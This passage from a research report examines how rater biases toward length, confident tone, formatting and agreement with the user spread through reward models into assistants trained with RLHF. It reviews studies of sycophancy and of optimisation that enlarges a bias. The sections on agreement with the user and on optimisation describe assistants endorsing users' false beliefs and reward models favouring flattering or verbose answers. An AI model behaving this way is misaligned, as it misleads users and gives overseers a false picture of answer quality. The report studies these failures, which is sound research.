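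The most serious limitation is that few of the sweeps clearly include supervisors close to chance. Lu and Liu's weakest supervisor had a perplexity of 21, whereas a model that guessed evenly among the 128,256 tokens in their vocabulary would have a perplexity of 128,256. The weakest mathematics supervisor solved 4.3% of its problems, which is above chance because the answers were very hard to guess. Even the smallest models in the GPT-4 family had trained on true answers before they labelled anything, so they may already have been mid-strength on many tasks.

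If students copy errors most from supervisors that are about 60% accurate on yes-or-no questions, a sweep that starts at 60% will show harm falling steadily as supervisors improve. The sweep would show the same pattern if the weakest supervisors always did the most harm. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need several supervisors between 50% and 60% accuracy, all weakened in the same way.

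## Simple errors in human ratings

The supervisors in most of these experiments are small models standing in for people. People often judge well overall but rely on simple cues when checking an answer would take effort. Developers of AI assistants use such judgements when they train a model on which of two answers people prefer.

### How a model learns from ranked pairs

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

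P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, so the raters are the supervisor and the reward model is the student. Developers then train an assistant to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A bias can spread from the raters to the reward model and then to the assistant.

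Burns and colleagues' reward models recovered little of the performance gap, but they learned from small language models, not from people.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced a preference for long answers from human raters to a reward model, and then to an assistant trained with it. In WebGPT, a dataset of about 20,000 human comparisons, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices predicted new ones with only 61.5% accuracy, yet its scores for answers to the same question correlated with length at 0.72. Training an assistant to maximise those scores raised its average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained.

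A lean of less than 6 percentage points toward longer answers had become a strong dependence on length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. Its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs it learned with confidence, and most of its confident mistakes favoured the longer answer. A simple cue can therefore dominate what a student learns even if it explains few of the supervisor's choices, as long as the other reasons are hard to learn. Burns and colleagues' students likewise quickly learned errors planted on the longest items.

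Choosing the longer answer is not always a mistake. If longer answers were usually better, even a perfect rater would choose them more than half the time, so the 55.7% figure does not show how many choices were wrong. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, as a judge, favoured more detailed answers but marked down answers made of the same text pasted three times. This suggests that it responded partly to the amount of information, not just the word count. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), human participants were better at telling whether an answer was correct when it was medium-length than when it was short, but long answers gave no comparable benefit.

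### Confident tone and formatting

An assertive tone makes factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to vary how assertive and complex their answers were, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were correlated at 0.68, although good answers may also sound more assured.

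In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one cue at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. On average, the cues correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

Some of these preferences were already in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have extended a real association to cases where people do not share the preference. Such a mistake is not copied in the strict sense, because the raters would not have made it. Some of the gap may also reflect differences between raters, since Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges did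 not produce the training data.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers rated by crowdworkers. They used a language model to compare the answers on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also preferred truthful answers.

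In a second test, crowdworkers without internet access compared two answers to a user with a misconception. One explained the mistake, and the other, sycophantic answer argued persuasively that the user was right. People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time, which is poor but closer to guessing than to following a consistent rule.

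Agreeing with the user is an error only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model assess both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The next table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the claim more than the alternative did, minus how often it agreed less.

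| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement was therefore appropriate. The last column varies so much that a preference for unwarranted agreement cannot be a fixed trait of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it depends on who rates the answers, which examples they see and what instructions they get.

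Raters may also favour answers that match their own views. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since a rater who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it.

### Optimisation can enlarge a bias

Even if a reward model reproduces the raters' bias exactly, the assistant can end up much more biased than the raters. The idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse multiplies the assistant's original probability of giving an answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

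Suppose an assistant gives long and short answers equally often, the answers are equally good, and raters choose the long one 55.7% of the time, as in WebGPT. A reward model that fits these ratings perfectly scores long answers higher than short ones by ln(0.557 / 0.443), or about 0.23. The share of the assistant's answers that are long will be 56% with β = 1, 76% with β = 5, and 91% with β = 10.

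An assistant can thus show much more bias than its reward model learned from the raters, so a test of the mid-strength hypothesis should compare the raters with the reward model before any optimisation.

Optimisation can also reduce a bias. Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Sharma and colleagues had also found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning while others decreased.

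### Attempts to remove the bias

Singhal and colleagues tried removing training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The results differed between their three datasets:

| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human ratings | 0.72, −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange, user votes on technical answers | 0.55, −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
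| RLCD, artificially generated preferences | 0.67, 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

Without the length cue, the reward model was barely better than guessing on WebGPT, but on Stack Exchange it still had useful information about quality. An assistant trained with it wrote much shorter answers than one trained with the original reward model, and language-model judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time.

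Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs that ranked a good answer without an exaggerated cue above an answer with one. Across the five cues, the reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the original models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

Corrections can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two length corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. According to the paper, correcting for length can also affect sycophancy and expressed confidence. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and they have not tested their version in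 training.

### Raters of different skill

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could have raters at several skill levels judge the same pairs, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices. None of the studies found for this report did this, but a few compare novices with experts or weaker model judges with stronger ones.

The most relevant study is Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023). For 40 general questions, they prepared answers of about 50 or 100 words, some with deliberate errors, and asked four kinds of judges to compare them. The expert judges were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji summarised the judges' choices as Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate who will win. The table converts these ratings into the expected score of a long answer against a short, correct one, with a tie counting as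 half a win.

| Judge | Long answer correct | Long answer with several minor factual errors | Long answer with several major factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 67% | 59% | 58% |
| Experts | 68% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude-1 | 82% | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 65% | 21% |

A reward model that fitted the crowdworkers' choices would rank a long answer with major errors above a short, correct one, while a model that fitted the experts' choices would do the reverse. On this evidence, the less skilled raters pass on more of the error, but comparing two groups cannot show whether raters of intermediate skill would pass on even more. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their figures are rough.

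Most of the crowdworkers' scores are close to 50%, which gives some support to the idea that weak supervisors' errors resemble noise. A reward model can still learn a 58% preference if it has enough ratings. The two language models were more decisive, and both favoured long answers with minor errors more often than the crowdworkers did. But GPT-4 was the best of the four judges at rejecting major errors, so the judges' ranking depends on the type of error.

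*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared raters on MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair of responses. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the two experts disagreed on half of all pairs, so their choices are an unreliable standard of truth. Jha did not examine whether length or tone explained the differences between the groups, or train reward models on the two sets of labels.

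Expertise can make a large difference in how people judge creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing strongly preferred human prose to the output of prompted AI models, while 516 other college-educated readers tended to judge the AI text better written. The general readers also agreed with one another much less, scoring 0.08 against the trained readers' 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, a difference in taste is not necessarily an error. Expertise does not always matter this much. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants, who included therapists, rated AI answers above those written by therapists.

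Stronger model judges often rely less on simple cues:

- In *REPA* (2025), a study of Russian-language judges, GigaChat Lite chose the longer answer more often than the larger GigaChat Max.
- In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), letting a model reason before judging made it 5 to 12 points more consistent on difficult chat comparisons when misleading cues were present.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes two judges that were about equally accurate on unaltered answers, but one was more than twice as susceptible to bias as the other.

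### Why people have no single position on the scale

Researchers can rank models in a family by size, but a person has no single level of strength. A doctor may be about as strong as an AI system on medical questions but far behind it on tax law. A rater also becomes a stronger supervisor with more time or access to reference material. Even model judges can be hard to rank. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the most lenient judge on one benchmark was among the harshest on another.

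An average over different tasks can therefore be misleading. Suppose a rater judges 500 pairs on everyday topics with 95% accuracy and 500 on specialist topics with 55% accuracy. The overall accuracy of 75% looks middling, but the rater is strong on everyday topics and barely better than chance on specialist ones, which account for 225 of the 250 errors. If the rater chose the longer answer whenever the content was too difficult to judge, a reward model could learn a length bias mainly from the topics where the rater was weakest.

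People who cannot judge an answer's substance can still judge it by its length or confident tone. This is a problem for the hypothesis, which expects very weak supervisors to err almost at random. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated AI advice for people whose abusers use technology to harm them. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed, yet most participants felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice. The study did not identify the source of their confidence. If it came from a cue such as tone, even raters who could not tell good advice from bad would make errors that a student could learn.
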